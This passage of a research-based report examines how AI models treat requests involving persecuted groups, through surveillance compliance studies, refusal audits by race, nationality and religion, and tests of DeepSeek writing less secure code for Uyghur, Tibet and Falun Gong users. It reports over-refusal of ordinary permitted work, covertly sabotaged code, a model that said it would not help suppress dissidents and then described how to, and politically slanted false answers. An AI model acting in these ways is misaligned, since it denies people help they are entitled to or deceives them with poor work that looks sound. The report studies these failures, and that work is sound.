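The other three models also complied more with requests involving surveillance than with those involving human rights violations, probably because forced sterilisation sounds monstrous in any wording, while surveillance resembles ordinary software work. This is bad for persecuted minorities because surveillance often precedes such violations and is used to identify the victims. However, the scores don't separate requests about minorities from others in each category, and developers have since replaced all of the commercial models.

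Models also complied more often when a prompt concerned the United States, Britain or Latin America, or was set before or after the twentieth century. Perhaps they detect persecution best when it resembles that of the notorious twentieth-century regimes, which their training data describes at length. The evidence for this is weak, because each country appears only five times on average and the tasks requested also differed between countries.

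Pandey and colleagues deliberately left out requests that could plausibly be innocent. This made the responses easier to assess, because almost nobody would want a model to comply with the remaining ones. But it also removed the requests that most need judgement, including any that both the charity and the police bureau might send.

Hussain and Vincent (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant*, included requests that could be ordinary technical jobs. They used the free public version of ChatGPT between March and May 2026, without logging in, and started a new conversation for each prompt. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of 55 plain-language requests (60%). It mentioned a legal or ethical concern in 44% of its responses.

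The requests it helped with included one for a system to monitor the posts of journalists and activists and recommend follow-up action on each person, and one for a product that would secretly profile employees and predict which of them might file complaints. When asked about suppressing protests, ChatGPT said that it couldn't help with identifying or suppressing dissidents, but then described how such a system would work. A count of refusals based only on opening words would have wrongly included that response.

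ChatGPT helped with six of the seven requests about infrastructure, such as camera networks, but with only two of the seven for automated surveillance that would trigger consequences. So it did respond to some signs of danger. But the numbers are small, and one person judged all the responses, though two AI judges mostly agreed. Hussain and Vincent chose their prompts to show what kinds of help ChatGPT might give, not to represent what people usually ask, so the 60% isn't an estimate of how often it helps persecutors.

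Hall, by contrast, found that GPT-5.4 resisted every explicit request when tested at about the same time. The results probably differ mainly because of how the requests were worded. Hall's explicit requests stated an authoritarian aim, whereas many of Hussain and Vincent's described a technical system without stating its purpose. For example, a request to process 500 camera feeds at once could come from an airport or a secret police force. The free version of ChatGPT may also have used a weaker model, and the researchers scored responses differently.

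### Why rare requests are hard to catch

If requests that serve persecution are rare, even a very good detector would raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 out of a million requests about some group serve persecution, and a detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would correctly flag 90 requests and wrongly flag 9,999, so only 0.9% of the flagged requests would serve persecution.

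These numbers are illustrative, but the calculation works for any others. Let *p* be the share of requests that are persecuting, *s* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of the rest that it wrongly flags. The share of flagged requests that really are persecuting is

*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

The next table keeps *s* at 90% and changes the other two.

| Persecuting requests per million | Share of the rest wrongly flagged | Requests flagged | Persecuting share of those |
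|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 10,089 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 1,090 | 8% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 190 | 47% |
| 50,000 | 1% | 54,500 | 83% |

The last row uses the 5% base rate from the earlier example of 1,000 requesters. The detector is the same as in the first row, but most of its flags are now correct. So people who disagree about whether a model should act on such flags may be guessing differently about who sends the requests.

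In the first row, a flag raises the chance that a request is meant for persecution from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 112. The flag is strong evidence, but that chance is still slightly below the threshold of about 1% at which refusal became worthwhile in one of the earlier examples, so even a flagged request might deserve help.

A second sign would change this, as the request for home addresses did in the earlier example. If another check were just as accurate and made its mistakes independently of the detector, it would flag 81 persecuting requests and about 100 others among the 10,089 already flagged, so 45% of the requests flagged by both would be persecuting.

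Looking at whole accounts could help even more. Suppose the million requests come from 10,000 accounts that send 100 each, and all the persecuting requests come from a single account. The detector would flag about 90 of that account's requests but, on average, only one from each of the others. An ordinary account would almost never have ten requests flagged, so the provider could easily find the persecutor.

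But this assumes that the detector's mistakes are random. If something about the charity's work triggers the detector, it may flag nearly everything the charity sends. The charity's account would then look just like the persecutor's, and the provider would have to ask both what they are doing.

Developers can usually get a model to refuse fewer harmless requests by accepting that it will help with more harmful ones, and vice versa. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. To balance the two errors well, a developer would need to know both error rates for requests about a persecuted group. The Dictatorship Eval gives an idea of how many bad requests models catch, but not of how many good ones they would stop.

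### A test that changes only the population

None of these studies measures whether a model becomes less willing to analyse the same texts when only the authors' identity changes. Khorramrouz and Levy changed only the group's name, but they did so in hateful requests that a model should refuse for any group. Dasanaike varied the people and kept the task fixed, but measured accuracy rather than willingness.

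The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) applied a similar idea to criticism of governments. The Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, asked ten commercial models for material critical of governments and leaders around the world. On average, the models refused 14% of requests about permissive countries and 34% of requests about restrictive ones. This suggests that the country named in a request can affect whether a model helps, and here the difference favoured repressive governments over their critics. However, the models were asked to write about governments, not to analyse people whom a government might harm.

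A paired test could fill the gap. Researchers would write 200 small batches of posts about everyday matters, such as a late bus or a hospital bill, under account names that reveal nothing. They would ask the model to score each post for anger from 0 to 3, as in the pipeline described at the start. Then they would change only three facts in the prompt.

| What changes | Versions |
|---|---|
| The authors | Uyghurs in Kashgar; Uyghurs in Munich; Danes in Copenhagen; an invented people; no group named |
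| The requester | A police bureau; a charity; an airline; nobody named |
| The output | A score for each post; totals for each district; a ranking of the authors |

This gives 60 versions of each batch, or 12,000 prompts. Comparing the Kashgar and Munich versions would show whether a model responds to the danger people face or only to the word "Uyghur". The invented people allow a similar test. If some prompts add that the requester's government is detaining the invented people, a model that applies a principle should become more careful with those prompts, while one relying on a memorised list of groups would not.

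In the first round, all the posts should be in English and presented as translations. Otherwise a model might refuse a Uyghur post only because it reads Uyghur badly. A second round could use the original languages and add one such as Faroese. Faroese also has little text online, but no state persecutes its speakers. If the model refused Faroese posts as often as Uyghur ones, weak language skills would be the more likely reason for the refusals.

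The comparison depends on the pairs in which the model helps with one version and refuses the other. Suppose the police bureau asks for a ranking of all 200 batches. The model refuses only the Uyghurs-in-Kashgar version in 30 of them, refuses only the Danish version in 10, and treats both versions alike in the other 160. If the population made no difference, the 40 mismatched pairs should divide about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would happen by chance only about 0.2% of the time.

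Researchers would have to compare a gap of this kind with the gap for other requesters before they could tell whether the model was behaving well. In the invented results below, two models look identical if researchers test only requests from the police.

| Model | Police: refusals for Uyghurs and Danes | Charity: refusals for Uyghurs and Danes |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to the whole situation | 80% and 40% | 10% and 8% |
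| Responds to the group's name | 80% and 40% | 70% and 8% |

The second model would fail the charity, but a test that measured only resistance to persecutors would not detect this. A model that ignored the population would show no difference in help between populations for either requester.

Researchers should also compare the model's scores. If a complaint about a late bus gets a 1 when a Dane writes it and a 2 when a Uyghur does, the model is rating the Uyghur as angrier for the same words. That error could put someone higher on a police list even though the model never refused a request. Lower accuracy for one group could also mean that the model was doing worse work with no visible sign of it, which the charity would want to know.

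The test would not show whether a model can tell a real charity from a false one, since it only varies what the requester says. But it would need fairly few resources. Dasanaike, a doctoral student who wrote both name studies alone, collected far more than 12,000 responses just for the American part of the work.

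## Evidence that refusals fall unequally on groups

The closest studies to that paired test gave models ordinary jobs, such as labelling names or translating news, and counted how often they failed to complete the task for each group's material. The studies often found large differences between groups, but such differences aren't always discrimination. A model may skip one group's names because they are hard to classify, or refuse posts about another group because they contain more violence.

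### Names that come back without a label

North Carolina's voter file records voters' self-reported race, so researchers can check a model's guesses against it. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, gave three models the names of 19,998 of these voters and asked for each voter's race, allowing "Unknown" as an answer. The table shows the share of each group that got no usable label.

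| Self-reported race | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 75.0% | 17.4% | 6.2% |
| White | 67.5% | 10.5% | 3.1% |
| Asian | 29.4% | 6.0% | 7.3% |
| Hispanic | 18.2% | 2.2% | 2.0% |

Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, got 89.3% of the names it labelled right, but that figure leaves out the names it didn't label. The sample was 25% Black by design, but based on Haiku's labels, the figure would be 9.7%. Missing labels caused most of this error. Black voters made up only about 13% of the people Haiku labelled, so it would have roughly halved their share even if every label had been correct.

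The figures in the table combine refusals with apparent doubt. Haiku refused outright for 20.9% of all voters, by returning nothing or stating that it wouldn't classify people by race. It answered "Unknown" for another 29.0%. Gemini hardly ever refused when given the same names, so Haiku's refusals presumably come from how Anthropic trained it.

The "Unknown" answers look more like ordinary uncertainty. Black and White Americans share many surnames, and a traditional tool that used only surnames classified 82% of the Black voters as White. Haiku also tended to skip names that other software classified less accurately. Pyethnicity, a program trained on voter files, was right about 90.0% of the voters Haiku labelled but only 66.6% of those Haiku didn't label.

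Uncertainty can't fully explain the pattern. In a smaller test, Pipal and colleagues added each voter's county, which should have made guessing easier, but the share of voters that Haiku labelled fell from 53.8% to 31.1%. Perhaps adding the county made the request look more like a question about a particular person. If so, the caution is reasonable, because a name with a place is more useful to someone trying to find that person, whatever their race. The experiment couldn't establish how much of the pattern comes from safety training.

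A missing label can also reveal information about a person, as with the hotel guest list in the previous section. Among equal numbers of Black and Hispanic voters, someone whom Haiku left unlabelled would be about four times as likely to be Black as Hispanic. Pipal and colleagues added Haiku's answers, including its refusals, to a standard method that predicts race from surnames and addresses. The method's accuracy rose from 74.1% to at least 77.9%, partly because the way Haiku declined was a clue to the voter's race.

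### How missing labels distort research on inequality

Social scientists mostly label names to compare groups. If they drop the people without labels, the comparison is biased whenever the reason for a missing label is related to what they are measuring.

Suppose a bank has 1,000 Black applicants, half of them young. It approves 40% of the young ones and 60% of the older ones, or 50% overall. A model labels 300 of the young applicants and 100 of the older ones, all correctly. The approval rate among these 400 people is 45%. If the bank approves 60% of White applicants and the ones the model labels are representative, a researcher would report a gap of 15 points when the real one is 10. In another dataset, uneven labelling could hide a gap.

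Something similar happened with the real voters. White voters were on average 4.3 years older than Black voters, but Haiku's labels implied a gap of about 10.3 years. Most of the error came from which voters it left out. Black voters for whom it answered "Unknown" were 55.0 years old on average, compared with 50.1 for all Black voters, so omitting them widened the estimated gap. Those it refused outright were younger, at 47.5, and omitting them narrowed the gap, but not by enough to correct it. A possible explanation is that distinctive first names are more common among younger people, but the data couldn't confirm this.

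Wrong labels can cause more error than missing ones. In the sample, 73.3% of Black voters and 20.4% of White voters were registered Democrats, a gap of 52.9 points. Haiku's labels gave a gap of about 34 points, which is 19 points too small, and missing labels accounted for only about 4 of those 19 points. Every tool that assigned each voter a single race understated the gap, by 36% to 65%. BIRDiE, a statistical method that uses probabilities instead of assigning each voter one race, came within 3 points of the true gap.

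A researcher wouldn't necessarily be better off if Haiku stopped declining to label names. In a trial with 200 names, telling Haiku that the labels would be aggregated for research raised the share it labelled from 50% to 82%. But its accuracy on the names it labelled fell from 80% to 61%, so many of the extra labels must have been wrong.

These numbers come from one state, two outcomes and small models that now have newer versions. They show that the problem can be serious, but we can't use them to estimate how large it would be elsewhere.

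### News and testimony that models won't translate

The GDELT Project, which monitors news coverage around the world, complained early about refusals in translation. Kalev Leetaru wrote its undated posts shortly after Meta released its SeamlessM4T translation model, so they seem to come from 2023. The posts are old, but they clearly describe what can go wrong.

According to the GDELT Project's *Discrimination, Bias & Western Utopia In LLM-Based Machine Translation*, models refused to translate news about Islam, indigenous peoples, LGBTQ people, women's issues and discrimination at "vastly higher rates" than other news. The translated news therefore often left out these groups and their complaints. The post gives no figures, so we can't tell how large the differences were or whether the refused articles contained more slurs and violence than the rest.

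Another of the posts, the GDELT Project's *More Experiments With LLM Translation*, shows why small samples need care. Google's PaLM model was given a Chinese news item to translate about a little girl who cut off a customer's hair in a beauty salon. PaLM blocked 6 of 11 attempts at the identical text, and its software returned no reason. If PaLM blocked each of two articles that often and someone tried each once, about half the time one would be blocked and the other translated. An observer could easily mistake this for bias against whoever the blocked article was about.

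Refusals of ordinary sentences were rare in a larger test. *MultiSlav* (2025), a project on translating Slavic languages, got empty answers for 0.55% of translations from GPT-3.5 and 0.12% from PaLM 2, both old models by then. But the target language made a difference. An English sentence about an exploding apartment was translated into Polish but triggered the filter when the target was Czech, although the Czech version seems no more dangerous.

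Models refuse more often when a text is violent or hateful, which is a problem for people whose work is to read such texts. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) tested a method for finding abuse in many languages by having a model translate each post into English for an English classifier to check. Llama 3 declined to translate some of the toxic posts, so the classifier never received them. A model with extra training in translation refused less in every language. Tekgürler (2025), in *LLMs for Translation*, found that safety settings also prevented complete translations of historical texts, and warned that the same could happen to war victims' accounts in legal proceedings.

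These later findings concern languages and violent content rather than the groups a text is about. The claim that translation refusals affect minorities most is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited and old.

### Labels that drift towards neutral

A refusal is easier to notice than an altered translation. The GDELT Project's *When Machine Translation Begins To Encode "Values"* describes models that translated a text but changed its tone, for example by turning Kremlin statements into praise for Ukraine. A sentiment score for such a translation would be based on words the speaker never used, and nothing in the score would reveal the error.

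Rogers and Zhang (2025), in *A bias towards neutrality?*, looked for a related effect in classification. They had earlier collected more than 14,000 posts about Russia's war in Ukraine from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and had GPT-3.5 label posts as pro-Russian, pro-Ukrainian or neutral. GPT-3.5 labelled most of them neutral. Working with subject experts, Rogers and Zhang corrected the labels they thought were wrong, mostly from neutral to pro-Russian. The errors therefore mainly affected one political side and made Weibo look much more even-handed than the experts thought it was.

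To test whether guardrails were responsible, they repeated the task with Llama 2, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 and Falcon 7B. They had already measured how often these models refused to complete stereotypes. All four labelled most posts neutral, and the models that refused more often also labelled more posts neutral.

This is weaker evidence that guardrails caused the drift towards "neutral" answers than it seems. The models differed greatly in how readily they produced stereotypes but only slightly in how often they answered "neutral". If guardrails had caused the drift, Falcon, which often produced offensive completions, should have answered "neutral" far less often than Llama.

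The prompt may explain some of the disagreement over labels. It described neutral posts as factual updates that assign no blame. One disputed post reported that Hungary refused to support sanctions on Russian nuclear energy. The experts called it pro-Russian because of the wider story it belonged to, but a model that followed the prompt could reasonably call it neutral. The experts were also correcting GPT-3.5's labels rather than labelling the posts independently.

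Still, a drift towards neutral scores would matter a great deal to the charity that wants to find distressed Uyghurs. If a model scored a frightened post as calm, the person who wrote it would move down the charity's list and might never get a call. The police bureau's list would also be less accurate, which might protect some people, and neither the charity nor the bureau would know that the scores had drifted.

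### Rewriting hateful posts

Instead of deleting an abusive post, a website can ask a model to rewrite it politely. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, tested nine models on about 47,000 abusive posts from three English collections. They prompted each model to detoxify the text while preserving its meaning. Both outright refusals and unwanted moral commentary counted as refusals. Refusal rates ranged from 2.7% to 32.5%, depending on the model and the collection.

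To compare target groups, Im and colleagues divided each category's share of refusals by its share of all posts. A ratio of 1 means models refused posts about that category at the average rate.

| What the abusive post refers to | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Nationality | 1.63 |
| Religion | 1.49 |
| Political ideology | 1.36 |
| Ability or disability | 0.99 |
| Body type | 0.96 |
| Gender and sex | 0.81 |

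If models refused 10% of posts overall, they would refuse roughly 16% of those about nationality, somewhat more than 10% of those about race or sexual orientation, and 8% of those about gender. In French, Spanish, Chinese and Korean, posts about political ideology were the most over-represented among refusals.

The models also tended to refuse the more toxic posts, and the ratios don't adjust for this. Perhaps the posts about foreigners in these collections are more toxic than the posts about women. Swear words seem to matter less, since only about a fifth of the refused posts in the collection with the most references to groups contained any.

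Toxicity would be an odd reason to refuse, even if it explained every difference. The nastiest posts most need rewriting, so a model that refuses to rewrite them gives the least help to the groups that attract the worst abuse. But some of these "false" refusals are easier to defend than that label suggests. The prompt told the models to keep the meaning, and a demand to deport everyone of some nationality might persuade more people without its insults.

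### Harmless and hateful requests about groups

Test sets often contain more hateful prompts about some groups than about others, which can make a fair model look biased. Suppose a model refuses 5% of harmless prompts and 60% of hateful ones, regardless of the group they concern. If half the prompts about one group are hateful and a fifth of the prompts about another group are, the model will refuse 32.5% of prompts about the first group and 16% of prompts about the second.

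Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, corrected for this in an audit of 21 open-weight models. They measured each model's refusal rates for harmless and hateful prompts about each group, then applied those rates to the mix of prompts in the whole test. In the example above, both groups would have the same adjusted rate. In the real data, the adjustment changed refusal rates by up to 1.16 percentage points for Llama 3 8B and 2.16 for Teuken, a European model.

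That is small compared with some of the gaps among harmless prompts alone. Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latinos, compared with 8.6% of all harmless prompts in the same test. The related Llama 3 8B refused to respond to someone who wrote about being proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that its reply might seem discriminatory.

Across the 21 models, the rate of refusing harmless prompts had almost no correlation with the rate of complying with harmful ones, so models that refused more weren't safer overall. On one test, Llama 3 8B refused 11.1% of harmless prompts and Qwen 2.5 7B refused 0.8%, yet both complied with fewer than 1% of harmful ones.

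Models protected some groups less than others. Airavata, an Indian model, produced harmful answers to 9.0% of hateful prompts about mental disability, the highest rate for any model and group. Al Hasan and Biswas suspect that developers' safety data contains few examples of such abuse. The evidence here is weaker, because the two AI judges who scored the responses agreed closely about refusals but often disagreed about what was harmful. Many of the better models also complied with hateful prompts so rarely that the differences between groups were fractions of a percentage point.

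Khorramrouz and Levy inserted each of 41 group names into 800 hateful templates, changing nothing else, to make 32,800 prompts. Among religions, every model refused prompts about Jews and Muslims most often and prompts about Taoists least often. Prompts about Mexicans were among the three most refused for nationality in every model, while those about Americans, Canadians and the French were among the least refused. Most models also refused prompts about transgender people more often than prompts about men or women, but GPT-4o showed no significant difference by gender.

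In this experiment, a refusal protects the group, and nobody asked the models to analyse anything. A model with the same tendency might well refuse to translate a Jewish family's letters or sort complaints from Mexican workers, and those refusals would hurt the people involved. Al Hasan and Biswas's results suggest that the tendency extends to harmless requests, at least in some open-weight models. Neither study covered Uyghurs.

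### When the user's identity changes the answer

People can also be refused help because of who they are, whatever they ask about. Khorramrouz and Levy cite an earlier paper, *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (Li, Chen and Saphra, 2024), which examined whether guardrails respond to details about a user, such as which American football team they support.

*No for Some, Yes for Others* found that adding a persona to classification prompts made models wrongly refuse much more often, 14.7% of the time on average. When the prompt included a Black persona and asked whether texts were polite or offensive, Llama models refused about 48% of the time and Google's Gemma 2 models about 9%. Such a large difference between developers suggests that the task did not require refusal.

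In *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), a model was told who the user was and asked to complete sentences from their openings. It completed 706 of the openings for some stated identities but refused them for others. One began "Collectivist anarchism could also be seen as". This count isn't conclusive by itself, because a model can respond differently to the same text. PaLM, for example, sometimes blocked and sometimes translated the same story about a haircut. *Dialect vs Demographics* therefore also compared refusal rates between identities statistically, and concluded that the user's stated identity was the most likely trigger for the refusals.

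### Telling discrimination from caution

Refusing requests about some groups more often than others may be justified if it reflects real differences in danger, such as those between Uyghurs in Kashgar and Danes in Copenhagen. To distinguish this from prejudice, an experiment must change the group while keeping the request the same, and independently measure how dangerous the answer would be.

| Study | Same request for every group? | What it can rule out |
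|---|---|---|
| Pipal and colleagues | Yes, but with different names | Little, since hard names and safety training both remain possible causes |
| Im and colleagues | Yes, but with different posts | Little, since some groups' posts may be more toxic |
| Al Hasan and Biswas | No | A different mix of harmless and hateful prompts |
| Khorramrouz and Levy | Yes | Differences in wording, but not in how much harm the answer could do |
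| *Dialect vs Demographics* | Yes | Differences in the text |

None of these studies measures danger directly. Khorramrouz and Levy, for instance, didn't assess how severe the harm to each group would be. Their results are compatible with the argument that hateful propaganda about Jews has led to murder far more often than propaganda about Taoists, and that a model should therefore be stricter about it. Khorramrouz and Levy want models to judge a request by its content and intent instead of the group it names. For hateful material, that seems the better rule, because honest users lose very little if a model refuses all of it.

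Discrimination is clearest when the task carries almost no risk for any group, because researchers then don't need to measure the risk. For example, no plausible danger explains why a model would finish a sentence about anarchism for one user but not another, or refuse to talk to someone about being Jewish.

Haiku's missing labels are harder to judge. It left two-thirds of White voters unlabelled but labelled more than four-fifths of Hispanic voters. If it were trying to protect people at risk, one might expect the opposite, since Hispanic Americans are arguably more exposed to immigration enforcement than White Americans. The pattern fits how ambiguous the names are much better than how much danger people face, which makes deliberate favouritism unlikely. Black voters still lose the most labels, so the effect is unequal even if prejudice didn't cause it.

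### Who bears the cost

Researchers who know about the problem can guard against it by counting missing labels separately for each group, comparing tools on the same names and using methods such as BIRDiE. But Haiku's 89.3% looks like the best score available, and someone who chooses it for that reason and drops the unlabelled names may publish a wrong estimate without noticing.

Refusals can keep moderators from seeing the posts they most need to see. If a model won't translate a death threat written in a language with few speakers, the threat stays online, where the people it was meant for can read it.

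Journalists face a similar problem with summaries and headlines. The GDELT Project's *Experiments In Meme Tracking* attributes this to guardrails designed to stop home users from tricking a model into writing something hateful. A news organisation can't control what the people in its articles do or say, and it needs a model that can summarise a politician's xenophobic speech without treating the editor as the speech's author. An editor may notice an error message, but probably not one story missing from a feed of thousands.

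Refusals may harm the very people that rights groups are trying to help. Uyghurs who write about beatings or suicide are probably among those most in need of a counsellor, but violent content also tends to trigger refusals. If the charity's software skips every post without a score, the charity could end up calling people with milder troubles first. For someone collecting testimony, a translation that leaves out the torture may be useless in court.

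Members of the group are harmed in several of these ways at once. Fewer of them appear in the statistics, abuse against them stays online longer, and a model may refuse to answer when they ask about their own lives. Some would still rather have a model refuse than label them. Pipal and colleagues point out that all of these tools sort people into categories they didn't choose, and a person may reasonably not want a stranger's software to guess her race from her name.

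Haiku's caution would have done little to hinder a persecutor in North Carolina, because other tools identified more of the Black voters. Haiku correctly labelled 16.8% of them, compared with 64.1% for pyethnicity and about half for Qwen, which anyone can run on a laptop without paying for each name. Refusals might protect people better where no good alternative exists, perhaps for a smaller group or a language with little software of its own. But researchers, moderators and charities would also have the hardest time finding another tool in those cases.

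## Models that treat groups differently along a state's political lines

The uneven refusals in the previous section mostly had no political pattern, but some models give less help to the groups and causes that a particular government dislikes. This is best documented in Chinese models, and it includes producing poor work that looks sound.

### Two tests of DeepSeek

CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, has twice tested whether DeepSeek writes worse code for people the Chinese government opposes. The Washington Post reported the first test on 16 September 2025, according to Stratfor's *DeepSeek's Chatbot Writes Code With More Security Flaws for Politically Sensitive Groups* (2025). CrowdStrike sent nearly identical requests in English, changing the people or place each program was for. DeepSeek refused 61% of requests for projects linked to the terrorist group Islamic State and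 45% of those linked to Falun Gong, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries*. Western models also refuse requests linked to terrorism but help with Falun Gong projects.

When DeepSeek did help, its code was sometimes worse for certain groups. According to Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, 22.8% of its code for industrial control systems normally had flaws, but this rose to 42.1% when the code was for Islamic State. Code for Tibet, Taiwan and Falun Gong was also weaker than usual.

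CrowdStrike published the second test itself that November, in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). It ran DeepSeek-R1 directly from the open weights, so filters in DeepSeek's app couldn't affect the results. It used 50 programming tasks and added phrases such as "run by Uyghurs" or "based in Tibet" to the model's standing instructions. It tried each task five times with each of 121 combinations of phrases, for a total of 30,250 prompts. Another model graded the code's security, and its judgements of which code was vulnerable were 91% accurate on a sample that a person had also graded.

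R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the instructions contained no added phrase, and 27.2% of the time when they said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. Mentioning Uyghurs or Falun Gong also made the code significantly less secure. The two tests had different baselines, so their percentages shouldn't be combined.

The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Each combination of phrases produced 250 responses, so 27.2% is 68 flawed programs, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. Across 120 combinations, chance alone would probably produce one or two gaps that large. Stronger evidence is that several of the subjects with worse code are ones the Chinese government considers sensitive. *SecDrift* (2026), which named ordinary business sectors in its prompts instead, found no consistent effect on security.

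### Why the code got worse

One explanation is sabotage, since flawed code would leave an opponent's systems open to hackers. The Washington think tank FDD (2025) treated the results as a sign of growing threats from Chinese influence and espionage. Another explanation is that the training data contains fewer good programs from Tibet than from the United States. That can't explain the results for Falun Gong, which has its headquarters in the United States.

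CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably didn't train R1 to write insecure code. It suggests *emergent misalignment* as a possible cause, in which training a model on one narrow subject changes its behaviour elsewhere. If DeepSeek trained R1 to follow the Communist Party's positions, R1 may have learned to associate words like "Uyghurs" with bad things, and then behaved badly when they appeared. CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to know. Helen Toner of Georgetown University told the Washington Post that people had worried about such degraded code "largely without evidence".

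The refusals are easier to trace. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers. For some Falun Gong requests, that reasoning described Falun Gong as "a sensitive group" and included a detailed plan for the program, but R1 then refused to write it. CrowdStrike was running the bare model, so the refusals must have come from the model's training.

### Why a hidden flaw is worse than a refusal

CrowdStrike also asked R1 for a website for a Uyghur community, with a sign-up form and a page for managing accounts. The result looked finished, but anyone could open the management page and see the users' data. When CrowdStrike repeated the request, every website had severe flaws, and 35% of the websites protected passwords badly or not at all. A website for football fans had much milder problems.

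If R1 had refused, the Uyghur group would have lost a few minutes and looked for another tool. Instead, the group might have launched a site that showed its members' names to any visitor, including the police bureau that wants a list of Uyghurs.

The group also couldn't tell from its own experience that R1 was treating it differently. About 48 of the 68 flawed programs for Tibet would have been expected anyway, so a flaw in one program doesn't show that the word "Tibet" caused it. Seeing the difference requires comparing hundreds of programs.

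The same problem applies to scoring text, so it would be risky for a model to secretly give a persecutor wrong scores. The model could mistake the charity for the bureau, and the bureau's officers could act on the wrong scores and go to other people's homes.

### The same petition in two countries

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a country's name alone changes a model's willingness to help. They wrote 72 requests from an ordinary citizen asking for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition or writing about a new policy. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, that differed only in the city names and the word for the government.

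They sent these to ten models and counted explicit refusals.

| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Kimi, a Chinese model, gave a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city. When asked about Chinese cities, it refused and pointed the user to official channels.

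The Chinese models also refused more when a request involved organising other people. Even when the activity supported the government, they refused 23.6% of requests that involved expressing support and 53.7% of those that involved mobilising others. This pattern fits research showing that Chinese censors tolerate some criticism but try to stop people from acting together.

When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the gap between countries shrank from about 62 percentage points to 20, partly because the Chinese models more often avoided the request without refusing it, for example by giving heavily qualified advice. Such answers made up 23% of the total in Chinese and 2% in English, so counting only refusals would make the models look more helpful than they were.

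The experiment shows that naming China changes the response, because almost nothing else in the request changed, but it doesn't show why. Chinese and American developers work under different laws but also use different training data and methods, and Liu and colleagues don't claim that Chinese regulation caused the gap. They also compared political requests with other harmful ones to see whether Chinese models were especially strict about politics. The result suggested that they were, but a difference at least as large would appear in about 24% of random regroupings of the eight models.

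### Questions about Chinese politics

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) examines access to information rather than practical help. Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models from 2023 and 2025. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the questions, while the others refused at most 2.8%.

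About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models in the comparison. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. A student who had never heard of Liu could easily believe this, whereas a refusal would at least suggest that something was missing.

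China's 2023 rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that undermines national unity. Pan and Xu tested whether something other than these rules could explain the results. The gap between Chinese and other models was much smaller for 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that the Chinese models weren't simply less capable. Asking in English instead of Chinese also made less difference than asking a foreign model instead of a Chinese one, so the language of the training data can't fully explain the gap. The study is observational, and Pan and Xu say it doesn't prove that the rules caused the refusals.

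Newer models may refuse less often without being more open. Frank (2026) found in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* that refusals in one family of Chinese models fell from 25% to zero over three generations, while the models' answers moved closer to the Communist Party's line. An AI judge scored the slant, so the exact scores are uncertain. In September 2026 the German company Aleph Alpha published a test of 967 sensitive topics, in which models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers only 17% to 41% of the time, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026).

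### When caution suits the ruler

American models also refused Liu and colleagues' requests much more often when the requests concerned China. The Oversight Board found a similar pattern across several countries in the study mentioned earlier. Models refused 34% of requests about restrictive governments and 14% of requests about permissive ones. The requests were for protest flyers and satirical limericks, and the Board sent them from Australia, where both are legal.

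Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 59% of these requests for restrictive countries and 16% for permissive ones. It made all five flyers requested about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles, but none about Xi Jinping or the king of Thailand. It sometimes explained that a flyer could put people at risk. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's laws against insulting the monarchy. The Board warns that a model's stated reasons don't reliably explain its behaviour, and doesn't claim to know what caused the gap. GPT-5.2 refused about equally often for both kinds of country and Grok 4 Fast never refused, so the gap isn't inevitable.

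Someone who hands out such a flyer in Riyadh could go to prison, so worrying about risk is reasonable. But if models refuse more when the punishment is harsher, a government can reduce criticism abroad by punishing its critics at home more severely. A Saudi exile in Brisbane then loses help because of a law that doesn't apply there. Russian speakers have also had less help with questions about their own president, whatever the reason. Google's Bard once refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but only 19% in English, according to research cited in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026).

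Protecting people doesn't explain the whole pattern either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests to criticise Taiwan's authorities, even though Taiwan has strong protections for speech. It refused an average of 7.5% for the other four permissive countries.

Whether a model should refuse depends partly on who would bear the risk. The police bureau's request for a ranking of angry Uyghurs endangers people who have no say in it, whereas a dissident who asks for a flyer is usually the person most at risk and may understand the danger far better than the model does. The model could respect the dissident's choice by giving a warning and still making the flyer. The case for refusing is stronger if the flyer would expose somebody else, for example by listing the organisers' home addresses.

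### Could protection become denial of service?

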